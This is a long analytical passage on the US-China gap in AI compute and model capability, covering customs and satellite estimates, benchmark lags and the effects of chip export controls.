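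However, the records describe goods very broadly. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* tracks AI hardware through three product codes, which cover processing units such as servers, other computer units, and parts. All three include goods unrelated to AI, and some AI hardware falls under other codes. In 2024, China and Hong Kong together imported $98 billion of goods under these codes, and the United States imported $128 billion. These totals are fairly close, but they are a poor measure of AI compute. Sales of Nvidia's H20, the main AI chip that China could legally buy that year, came to only about $12 billion, according to analysts cited by Epoch AI. Most of the rest of the $98 billion was presumably ordinary computer equipment, parts for Chinese assembly lines, and goods passing through Hong Kong.

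Trade between Taiwan and the United States in 2024 shows how far two customs offices can differ in classifying the same goods, even when neither side has much reason to hide them:

| Product code | Taiwan's recorded exports | American recorded imports |
|---|---|---|
| Processing units, including servers (8471.50) | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Other computer units (8471.80) | $31.8 billion | $6.7 billion |
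| Parts (8473.30) | $6.8 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Total | $54.5 billion | $47.6 billion |

American officials seem to have recorded as parts much of what Taiwanese officials called computer units. Adding the three codes together avoids most of the problem, because the two governments' totals are within 15% of each other. Their server figures also matched closely that year, which makes it harder to blame classification alone for the sixfold gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. But from May to July 2025, the United States recorded 60% more imports under the server code than Taiwan recorded exports.

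Re-exports cause a different error. If Taiwan sends chips to Mexico for assembly into servers and Mexico sends the servers to Texas, adding up every country's imports counts the chips twice. An analyst has to subtract re-exports, so a country that under-reports them will seem to have kept hardware that has left. The Malaysian gap is an example, but moving the whole $3.2 billion from Malaysia's account to China's would add less than one percentage point to China's share of world compute.

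Customs records give values in dollars. Converting those values to rated performance at a single world price would overstate how much China received, because H20s provided much less performance per dollar than H100s.

### From cooling towers to chips

Researchers can estimate compute from satellite images without relying on company or customs reports. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies this method to Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building's roof indicates how much power the computers inside can draw.

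The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, and Cottier and Bye excluded them because AI servers need far more cooling than ordinary ones. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that these four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.

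Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which indicate that the blades were moving when the satellite took the picture. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be operating. Epoch AI also assumed that 76% of the racks were full, the rate reported for the surrounding district, and estimated that 170 megawatts were in use.

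The images can't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs chips four months after selling them, and filled each building with the mix of Ascends on sale at the time. These assumptions gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They compared the result with Huawei's total sales and found that Horinger would hold about 11% of all 910Cs. This comparison would catch an absurd estimate, such as more chips than Huawei has ever made, but it can't distinguish 81,000 H100e from 50,000 or 120,000.

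The 7% ratio of Horinger to Colossus 2, quoted earlier, rests on this estimate. The ratio could be anywhere from 3% to 12% because of the uncertainty about Horinger alone, and it changes whenever either site grows. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, puts the American site at 1,475,000 H100e, which is 18 times as large as Horinger, up from 14. If Horinger's fourth building opens in December, as Epoch AI expects, the ratio will return to 7%.

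### Why comparing sites is not comparing countries

The gap between the largest sites depends on both how many chips each country has and how it spreads them. If two countries each had a million H100e, one in a single site and the other split equally across ten, the first country's largest site would be ten times the size of the second's even though their totals were equal. Horinger holds less than 5% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs and found two other sites, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, that probably match or slightly exceed it. China seems to have several sites of this size but none close to the size of Colossus 2, so comparing only the largest sites exaggerates its national shortfall.

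Adding up every known site produces the opposite error. The Federal Reserve compared known AI clusters in July 2025 using a list compiled by Epoch AI, and found that American clusters had only 3.9 times the capacity of Chinese ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which introduced the list, estimated that it covered 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The paper considered the distribution among countries broadly representative, but the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figure as a lower bound.

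The Federal Reserve's caution looks justified. China's capacity on the list grew by the equivalent of only about 10,000 H100s between December 2024 and July 2025, but Huawei alone sold chips equivalent to about 570,000 H100s in 2025. Nearly all the new Chinese capacity was therefore missing from the list, and a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that China had almost stopped adding capacity.

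### How much do the estimates borrow from one another?

About 41% of ChinaTalk's total comes directly from Epoch AI's data on legal imports and Huawei's sales. Another 5%, the smuggling figure for 2024, comes from CNAS. The remaining 54% comes from ChinaTalk's own work and includes the least certain parts, which are rentals and smuggling in 2025.

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI agree closely on legal imports and Huawei's chips because they use largely the same numbers. The customs dataset is better confirmation because import records are a separate source, but it doesn't cover Chinese-made chips, which account for half of ChinaTalk's subtotal inside China.

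More of the estimates rely on Huawei's sales figures than on any other input. Epoch AI takes these figures from outside analysts, then uses them to estimate ownership and to choose which chips to assume for Horinger. If those analysts overcounted Ascends by 30%, ChinaTalk's total would be too high by about 160,000 H100e. The ownership estimate would be too high by a similar amount, so the two would still agree.

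All the shares also use roughly the same world total, which is calculated mainly by dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices. That total can be checked against figures from Jensen Huang, who said Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's numbers instead would add about 850,000 H100e to the world total and reduce China's share from 14.2% to 13.6%, so this error matters much less than the errors in the estimates for China.

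Repetition can make an estimate look better supported than it is. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites "one estimate" that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This could be ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000, which counts H100 equivalents rather than chips, or Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips, and in either case it isn't a third estimate.

### Which uncertainty matters most?

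One way to compare the inputs is to move each to the ends of its interval while holding the others at their central values. The American total here is 14.4 million H100e, or 72% of 20 million. That probably understates what American companies control, since five of them alone own 71% of the world's compute.

| Input changed | China's total (million H100e) | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | 2.4–3.6 | 6.0 to 4.0 times |
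| Smuggled chips | 2.6–3.7 | 5.6 to 3.9 times |
| Chinese-made chips | 2.5–3.0 | 5.8 to 4.7 times |
| Legal imports | 2.8–3.0 | 5.2 to 4.9 times |
| All four together | 1.8–4.8 | 8.2 to 3.0 times |

Rentals change the ratio most overall, though smuggling at its upper limit would bring China slightly closer. Better data on legal imports would hardly help. The smuggling estimate can also change suddenly. When prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, which raised China's overall total by less than 3%.

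The intervals don't fully allow for how well Chinese chips perform in practice. If Ascends and other Chinese chips delivered only half as much useful work per unit of rated speed as Nvidia's, China's total would fall to 2.4 million and the American advantage would rise to a factor of six, the same as with the lowest rental estimate.

### Could China really be ahead?

No combination of values within these intervals puts China ahead. Even the upper limit for China, 4.8 million H100e, is less than the roughly 5 million that Epoch AI attributes to Google alone.

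A higher smuggling estimate would not reverse the ranking either. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure covers only the chips' own power, it equals about 2.1 million H100e at the world average of 0.7 kilowatts per H100e, well above the top of Epoch AI's range. If it also covers cooling and the rest of the data centre, and the chips draw about half the power, it equals about 1.1 million. With the larger estimate and every other input at its upper limit, China would have 5.6 million H100e and the United States 2.6 times as much.

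Rentals could do the most to change the order, because an American chip rented to a Chinese company moves from the American total to the Chinese one. If everything inside China is at its upper limit and every rented chip comes out of the American total, Chinese companies would need to rent about 5.7 million H100e to draw level. That is more than three times the top of ChinaTalk's range and nearly two thirds of King's upper bound of 9 million.

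Licensed exports could have narrowed the gap more quickly than smuggling. McGuire concluded that if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The sales would have raised the Institute for Progress's total for China in 2026 from 4.6 million H100e to about 7.6 million. A year of 2.6-fold growth would take the American total to roughly 37 million H100e by the end of 2026. The United States would then have about five times as much compute as China with the sales, and eight times as much without them. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027 range from six to twelve times as much.

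The gap grows from fivefold at the end of 2025 to eightfold a year later, but the two Chinese totals come from different organisations, so this isn't a measured trend. A widening gap is still plausible. To keep its 14% share, China would have had to increase its compute 2.6-fold in 2026 as well, to about 7.4 million H100e. Almost none of the three million H200s in McGuire's scenario arrived, and Huawei's expected output for the year is under a million.

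## Does the lead in chips give a lead in AI models and military use?

American companies use about five times as much compute as Chinese companies, which at the past year's growth rate is a lag of about 20 months. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by much less, between four and ten months on most tests. The difference matters because the US government restricts chips to stay ahead in what they make possible, mainly better AI models and stronger armed forces.

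### Reading a lag off an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that American companies had built every model at the top of the index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

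As with compute, an analyst can look up the lag in dated records or calculate it. Here, the analyst calculates it by dividing the gap in points by the yearly growth of the top score, which Epoch AI estimates at 14 points a year since September 2024.

The two methods can give different lags. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have been four months and 8 points behind on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points equals seven months. The two figures differ because American scores rise in jumps. If an American company releases a model that scores 150 in January and one that scores 158 in May, a Chinese model that scores 150 in May is four months behind by date, but its 8-point deficit equals seven months at the average pace.

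The pace of progress also changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. At the older rate, an 8-point gap would have meant a lag of about thirteen months.

### What the US government's tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. NIST, its parent standards agency, says America's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Both are part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. CAISI therefore has some stake in the results, but it publishes its scores and methods.

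In its latest assessment of overall ability, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a lag of six months.

CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners developed to compare people who sat different tests. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

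**odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)**

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points higher solves it 76% of the time, and one 400 points higher solves it 91% of the time.

A single lag hides large differences between tests, as some of CAISI's scores show (all in per cent):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, average of three | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
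| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics tests are now too easy to show differences between the models. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as the best American models. PortBench is also the only private test in the table. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers sometimes end up in the model's training data.

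*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were eight to ten months behind on the eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the nine public ones. The estimated gap also depends on which American models are used for comparison. Commenters worked out that DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind if matched with three models from November 2025, but eight or nine months behind if matched with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

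In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. July's estimate of six months may not reflect progress, because the May tests included one of abstract reasoning that is missing from the July scores. On PortBench, the newer GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 43.8%, and the difference between them was well within the margin of error.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the US-China AI gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That figure can't be converted into a lead in months, and it depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2, for example, is about one percentage point behind the leader in mathematics and 38 points behind on PortBench.

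### One model, three verdicts

Honest assessments of the same model can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12.

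A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their joint test, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading models. So K3 was ahead in one kind of work, roughly level on the tests its maker chose, and far behind in cyberattacks.

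Here are the main estimates of the lag together:

| Estimate by | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private tests | 8–10 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public tests | 4–6 |
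| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber | 4 |

UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber capabilities for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap narrowed between then and mid-2026. It seems to have stopped narrowing since. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that Moonshot's October model performs about as well as one Anthropic released in June, and concludes that the gap has broadly held.

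### Models that companies keep back

Every lag in the table starts on the day a company announced or released a model. American and Chinese companies may both have used their models internally for months before release, but outsiders can't add that time because they don't know how long it was.

Partial releases also make the comparison harder. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind GPT-5.5 and 36 points behind Mythos Preview, so the size of the American lead depends on whether Mythos Preview is counted. A government would count it when assessing what its own agencies could do, but not when assessing what American businesses can buy.

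In September, five months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model could also build complete exploits on its own. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, cited this as a sign that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in cybersecurity. Five months is only slightly less than six, and it is within the range UK AISI published in July. The lag was therefore about the same, but the models anyone could download had become more capable.

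### How a large compute gap becomes a small model gap

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, so a follower pays less to reach a given level than the leader did. If efficiency improves at a steady yearly rate, the earlier formula for the lag becomes:

**lag = ln(compute ratio) / ln(compute growth × efficiency growth)**

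Compute has been growing 2.6-fold a year. Suppose better methods also cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A fivefold gap in compute would then put Chinese models about nine months behind (ln 5 / ln 7.8 years, where 7.8 is 2.6 × 3), compared with 20 months if only compute grew. This assumes that Chinese developers learn the new methods as soon as American ones do. Any delay would lengthen the lag.

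Z.ai's recent releases are consistent with fast gains in efficiency. GLM-5.3 uses the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, and the company attributed the whole improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Both claims come from Z.ai, which also rated GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.7 at coding, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 in its own software test.

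Distillation is the most disputed explanation. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves compute because the stronger model's owner has already done the trial and error behind those answers. The House Homeland Security Committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice.

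It is hard to measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. The best evidence would be a slowdown in that progress after American companies suddenly stopped distillation. Something like this may have begun. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes Z.ai's missed November target for GLM-5.5 partly to better safeguards against distillation. But the evidence is one anonymous source and one late model, and AI companies miss their targets for many reasons.

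Distillation might also explain why Chinese models do worse on some tests than on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a possible reason for K3's trouble with the hardest exploits. A model trained on another model's answers may learn little beyond what those answers cover. But tuning a model to public benchmarks would produce a similar pattern, so the scores alone can't show which happened.

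Chinese companies also train models on chips they rent outside China, so comparing their models only with the chips inside China makes the models look more surprising than they are.

The last reason is that, as Harithas argued, a country with far less compute overall can still match its rival's largest training run if it concentrates enough of its chips with one developer. A run on 100,000 H100s would take only 3.5% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. But China doesn't seem to have concentrated its chips that much. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, and they compete for the same chips.

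Nathan Lambert, who follows these models closely in his newsletter Interconnects, expected compute to matter more. In a passage that 4o4-ai quotes, he found it surprising that closed models "did not show a growing capability margin over open models". He also thinks closed models are more robust and more useful in general than open models with similar scores. If he is right, the published lags understate how far open models trail closed ones.

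### What the shortage of compute still limits

Defenders of the controls reply that compute also determines how often a company can release a new model, how many people can use it and how many ideas its researchers can try, so the best model's score is the wrong thing to measure.

Chinese developers have said that compute limits their progress, as Liang Wenfeng did when he complained about chip bans in 2024. In November 2026, people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but one of the people said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, and a company that wants the rule relaxed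 has reason to stress the damage, but they are still the most direct evidence that compute determines how quickly developers can release models.

A longer interval between releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. A company that is four months behind on the day of a release, for example, falls another month behind with every month that passes until its next model comes out.

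| Interval between releases | Lag at release | Average lag | Lag just before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 10 months | 16 months |

Analysts usually test a model soon after its release, so the published lags are closer to the second column than to the third. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole than for a single company, because another developer may release a good model in between.

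The number of users is harder to judge from outside. With a fifth of the compute and models of similar size, Chinese companies could serve about a fifth as much text. But when a company publishes its model's weights, others do much of the work of running it for users. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the model and ran it on rented Nvidia chips, as any American business can. Widespread use of Chinese models in the United States therefore doesn't show that China has plenty of chips.

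Low prices don't show that Chinese developers have caught up. The House Homeland Security Committee says the leading ones are running at heavy losses, with help from state funds and subsidised compute. CAISI reports that Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, enough to buy fewer than 4,000 H100s at the 2024 price of $28,000. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that the long-term contest is more about economics than ability, because revenue from AI pays for the next round of investment. If so, a chip shortage could slowly widen the gap by costing Chinese developers customers, even while benchmark scores stay close.

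There is almost no public evidence about the experiments researchers run on small models before a big training run. Most of the ideas they try fail, and a developer with little compute has to skip some of them. It can save a lot of compute by copying ideas that worked elsewhere, but this only helps it keep up with other developers. The American lead could therefore stay at a few months for years, because Chinese companies have too little compute to get ahead often but use it efficiently enough not to fall far behind.

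### What outsiders can observe of military use

Two kinds of public record connect Chinese AI with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Procurement notices, which C4ADS used to trace restricted chips, give the buyer and often the product. Blacklists, such as the Entity List, list companies that the US government considers a danger. Zhipu is on the Entity List, and the House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex to the company and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

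Neither procurement notices nor US listings of companies measure military use. A notice shows that an institute wanted to buy something, but not whether it arrived or how it was used. Notices also omit secret purchases and open-weight models, which a unit can download without buying anything. The number of notices could rise because the PLA is adopting AI faster or because more offices publish their tenders, and it could fall because offices have become more careful. A listing is even weaker evidence, because it records an American judgement about a company rather than anything the PLA has deployed.

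According to a Chinese summary on the website Huxiu, CNAS concluded that the leading Chinese AI models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses had kept the PLA from deploying them widely. Both obstacles have more to do with running models in the field than with the size of a country's data centres.

National chip totals are a poor guide to military use because the armed forces may need very few chips. A military network with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s would take 0.04% of the compute available to Chinese companies, and Beijing could supply the military before any commercial customer. Cutting China's total by half would probably hurt online shops and chatbots first. The controls would do more to limit military uses that need a great deal of compute, such as large simulations or thousands of AI agents working at once, but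 nobody outside the PLA knows how much it relies on those.

Model scores have a different weakness, which is that test conditions differ from those of real military use. Cyberattack is the military use closest to an existing test, but K3 was tested on a simulated company network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. It would presumably do worse against a defended network and better with skilled operators guiding it.

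Real attackers can also succeed with a model months behind the frontier. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an intruder used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026. Anyone can download such a model, so the breaches are not evidence about the PLA.

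## How much of the gap did the export controls cause?

America has roughly a fivefold advantage in compute. To find how much of that advantage the export controls caused, an analyst has to estimate how large it would be without them. It might be twofold, or it might still be fivefold, which would mean the controls caused none of it.

Any estimate also has to define "without the controls", which could mean without the October 2022 rules or without any restrictions imposed since 2018. Neither would mean free trade in chips, because the United States had for decades kept its most advanced chipmaking equipment from China while selling it older machines, as Gregory Allen notes in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

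Each way of estimating the missing gap puts something observable, or at least calculable, in its place:

| Method | What stands in for a world without controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Old market share | China's purchases before the controls | The market has changed since |
| Constructed history | A reasoned account of what SMIC would have done | Every step is a judgement |
| Uncontrolled products | Mature chips, solar panels | They differ in other ways too |
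| Before and after | The same trade a few months earlier | Other things change at the same time |
| Difference-in-differences | Similar firms or products that a rule missed | The two groups might have diverged anyway |
| Scenarios | A model run under several policies | The assumptions produce the result |

Most of the statistical studies use difference-in-differences, which calculates:

**effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group**

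The subtraction removes anything that hit both groups, such as a recession. It gives the right answer only if the groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

### An estimate from Nvidia's old market share

Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. Suppose Chinese companies had then received that share of the world's AI compute, with the total still at 20 million H100e and proportionally less for everyone else. The lags are calculated from the past year's 2.6-fold growth.

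| | China's compute (million H100e) | American advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 2.8 | 5.1 times | 20 months |
| With a 20% share | 4.0 | 3.4 times | 15 months |
| With a 25% share | 5.0 | 2.5 times | 12 months |

On these assumptions, the controls account for between a quarter and two fifths of the lag, and the United States would still be ahead without them. The effect would have been larger if the controls had worked better. Chinese companies get over half of their compute from smuggled and rented chips, and both trades would presumably be much smaller without the controls.

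The old share may be a poor guide, though, because it covered everything Nvidia sold, including graphics cards for games, and American spending on data centres has since grown enormously. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones. If Chinese companies would have spent just as little without the controls, the controls explain little of the gap. McGuire thinks they spend little mainly because they can't get the chips. ByteDance's plan to spend $14 billion on Nvidia chips if both governments' rules allowed it supports his view. Press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle are evidence against it, although the idle chips may belong mostly to badly run state firms rather than to the companies that are short of chips.

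*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) avoids guessing about demand by comparing the most powerful chip Nvidia could export each year with and without the rules. The 2025 limits held exports to a level that Nvidia had passed in 2020, and a later relaxation raised that to a level passed in 2024. The comparison assumes that the controls work perfectly and that no rival supplier steps in, so it shows how strict the rules are but not how much compute China lost.

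### If SMIC had received EUV machines

Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, argues in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if Washington had not pressed the Dutch government to block the sale. SMIC would probably then have bought many more, at over $100 million each, and Beijing would have increased its subsidies. By now, in his counterfactual, SMIC would make far more advanced AI chips than any company except TSMC, including Samsung and Intel. Western firms would have invested less because they expected SMIC to push prices down. Better tools would also have helped CXMT make high-bandwidth memory.

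The first step is well supported, because the Dutch government granted an export licence and then cancelled it. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) agrees that the lack of EUV machines has left Chinese AI companies badly short of compute. The later steps are more doubtful. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines and are still far behind TSMC, so the machines alone don't make a company a major producer of AI chips. Because both are so far behind, SMIC could also have taken second place while producing only a small fraction of TSMC's output.

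SMIC's prospects also depend on which other controls are removed. BIS put the company on the Entity List in December 2020 and normally refused it the American items needed to make chips at 10 nm and below. If that listing had still happened, SMIC would have had little more than a year to buy EUV machines and learn to use them with full American support. If there had been no restrictions at all, SMIC would have had better machines, but fewer customers would have depended on it, because Huawei could have kept ordering openly from TSMC and Chinese AI companies could have kept buying Nvidia's best chips. SMIC would have done best if only some controls were removed, so that it could buy tools freely while Chinese buyers were still shut out of foreign chips.

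Some evidence supports Miller. SMIC reached 7 nm without EUV, so it doesn't lack skilled engineers. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers could also help Chinese customers plan advanced factories and fix their machines, and industry sources told Allen that this help sometimes included contract research on advanced processes. Without the controls, SMIC would quite plausibly be well ahead of where it is now. Miller also suggests that it would be a close second to TSMC, which is much harder to judge. That might have required SMIC to buy enough machines, receive enough state money, reach good yields and win customers from TSMC. If each had an 80% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be about 40%.

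SMIC's actual position is also the result of partial controls. The American Enterprise Institute calls the continued sale of older immersion machines a critical gap in the controls. Miller's estimate compares free access with these incomplete controls, so it doesn't measure the effect of a full ban on immersion machines, which might have been considerably larger.

### Mature chips as a comparison

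Mature chips, the older kinds used in cars and household appliances, allow a comparison closer to an experiment, because China could buy most of the tools for making them. Miller argues that China's expansion has already discouraged Western investment in that market. Suppose China ends up with half of the world's capacity for mature chips while its AI chip output stays at about 5% of Nvidia's. The controls might not account for all of the difference.

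But advanced chips are much harder to make, and difficulty alone could produce most of that pattern. Allen concludes from a 2024 review by the research firm Bernstein of China's 2015 self-sufficiency targets that technical complexity and market conditions predict China's progress better than the presence of controls. Solar power is another example. The United States never restricted the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the machines. The Chinese company Naura is a leading domestic maker of equipment for both solar cells and chips. Yet Chinese firms supplied only 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought in 2023 (Bernstein puts it at 15%), almost all of it for mature chips, where the controls were weakest.

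Foreign companies are leaving the market for mature chips and are wary of building factories for them because they fear Chinese overcapacity, while TSMC and its rivals invest heavily in advanced chips. This difference in competition also helps explain why China is gaining share in mature chips but struggling in advanced ones.

The controls also affected mature chips, the comparison group. Allen writes that Chinese firms turned from rushing towards the most advanced chips to seeking leadership in older ones. If the controls took ten percentage points off China's share of advanced chips, and the diverted money added ten points to its share of mature chips, the comparison would show an effect of twenty points instead of ten. A better comparison product would be about as difficult to develop as an AI chip, and China would be free to develop it with imported tools, but there is no obvious candidate.

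### The H20 ban of 2025

The licence requirement for the H20 looks like a much cleaner test because it stopped sales of a single product on a known date, 9 April 2025. NVIDIA had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month (NVIDIA 2025) and expected to lose $8 billion in H20 revenue in the next (Fortune 2025). At about $12,000 a chip, $8 billion would have bought some 670,000 H20s, or 100,000 H100 equivalents.

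China's usable compute may not have fallen by that amount. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had expected a ban since the year before and had accumulated about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*. Those chips come to 150,000 H100e, more than the quarter's lost sales. The stockpiling distorts the before-and-after comparison because it inflated purchases before the ban and let companies keep installing chips after it. The months before April were also unusual because DeepSeek's success in January had set off a rush for H20s to run its models.

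Smuggling may have offset part of the quarter's loss. The *Financial Times* traced roughly 44,000 H100e of restricted chips to the following months, equal to over two fifths of the loss, but some of those chips would have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's smuggling model is not evidence that the ban increased smuggling, because Epoch AI assumed higher sales for those months when it built the model. The uncertainty in its total for smuggling through 2025 is about thirteen times as large as the quarter's loss, so an analyst could not detect the ban's effect in estimates of China's total compute.

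Within weeks of Washington's reversal in July, Chinese officials had called the H20 a security risk, summoned Nvidia to explain it and discouraged companies from buying it, as CNN's Liu reported in *Trump relaxed restrictions on a key AI chip for China*. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Nvidia never sold any H20s under the new policy. American rules were the sole barrier to the chip's sale for only about three months.

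McGuire thought in December 2025 that China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If so, the American limits were still part of the reason China lacked those H20s. But Beijing later resisted the much stronger H200 too, which better fits Brookings' explanation that Beijing had decided to protect its own chip industry and no longer trusted American supply.

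The American side is just as easy to misread, because growth in Nvidia's other sales can hide what it lost to the ban. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 5% in the quarter after the ban, from $39.1 billion to $41.1 billion, and was 56% higher than a year earlier. A before-and-after comparison would therefore show no loss. But if H20 sales fell to almost zero, the rest of the data-centre business must have grown by 19% in those three months.

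### Do the controls backfire?

Critics argue that the controls will eventually shrink the American lead, because money that Chinese companies would have spent on American chips now funds research on Chinese ones. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) argues that the restrictions have caused China some friction but accelerated its push for self-sufficiency and strengthened rival AI ecosystems. Castro is president of ITIF, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also describes the controls as an unintended catalyst for Chinese self-reliance.

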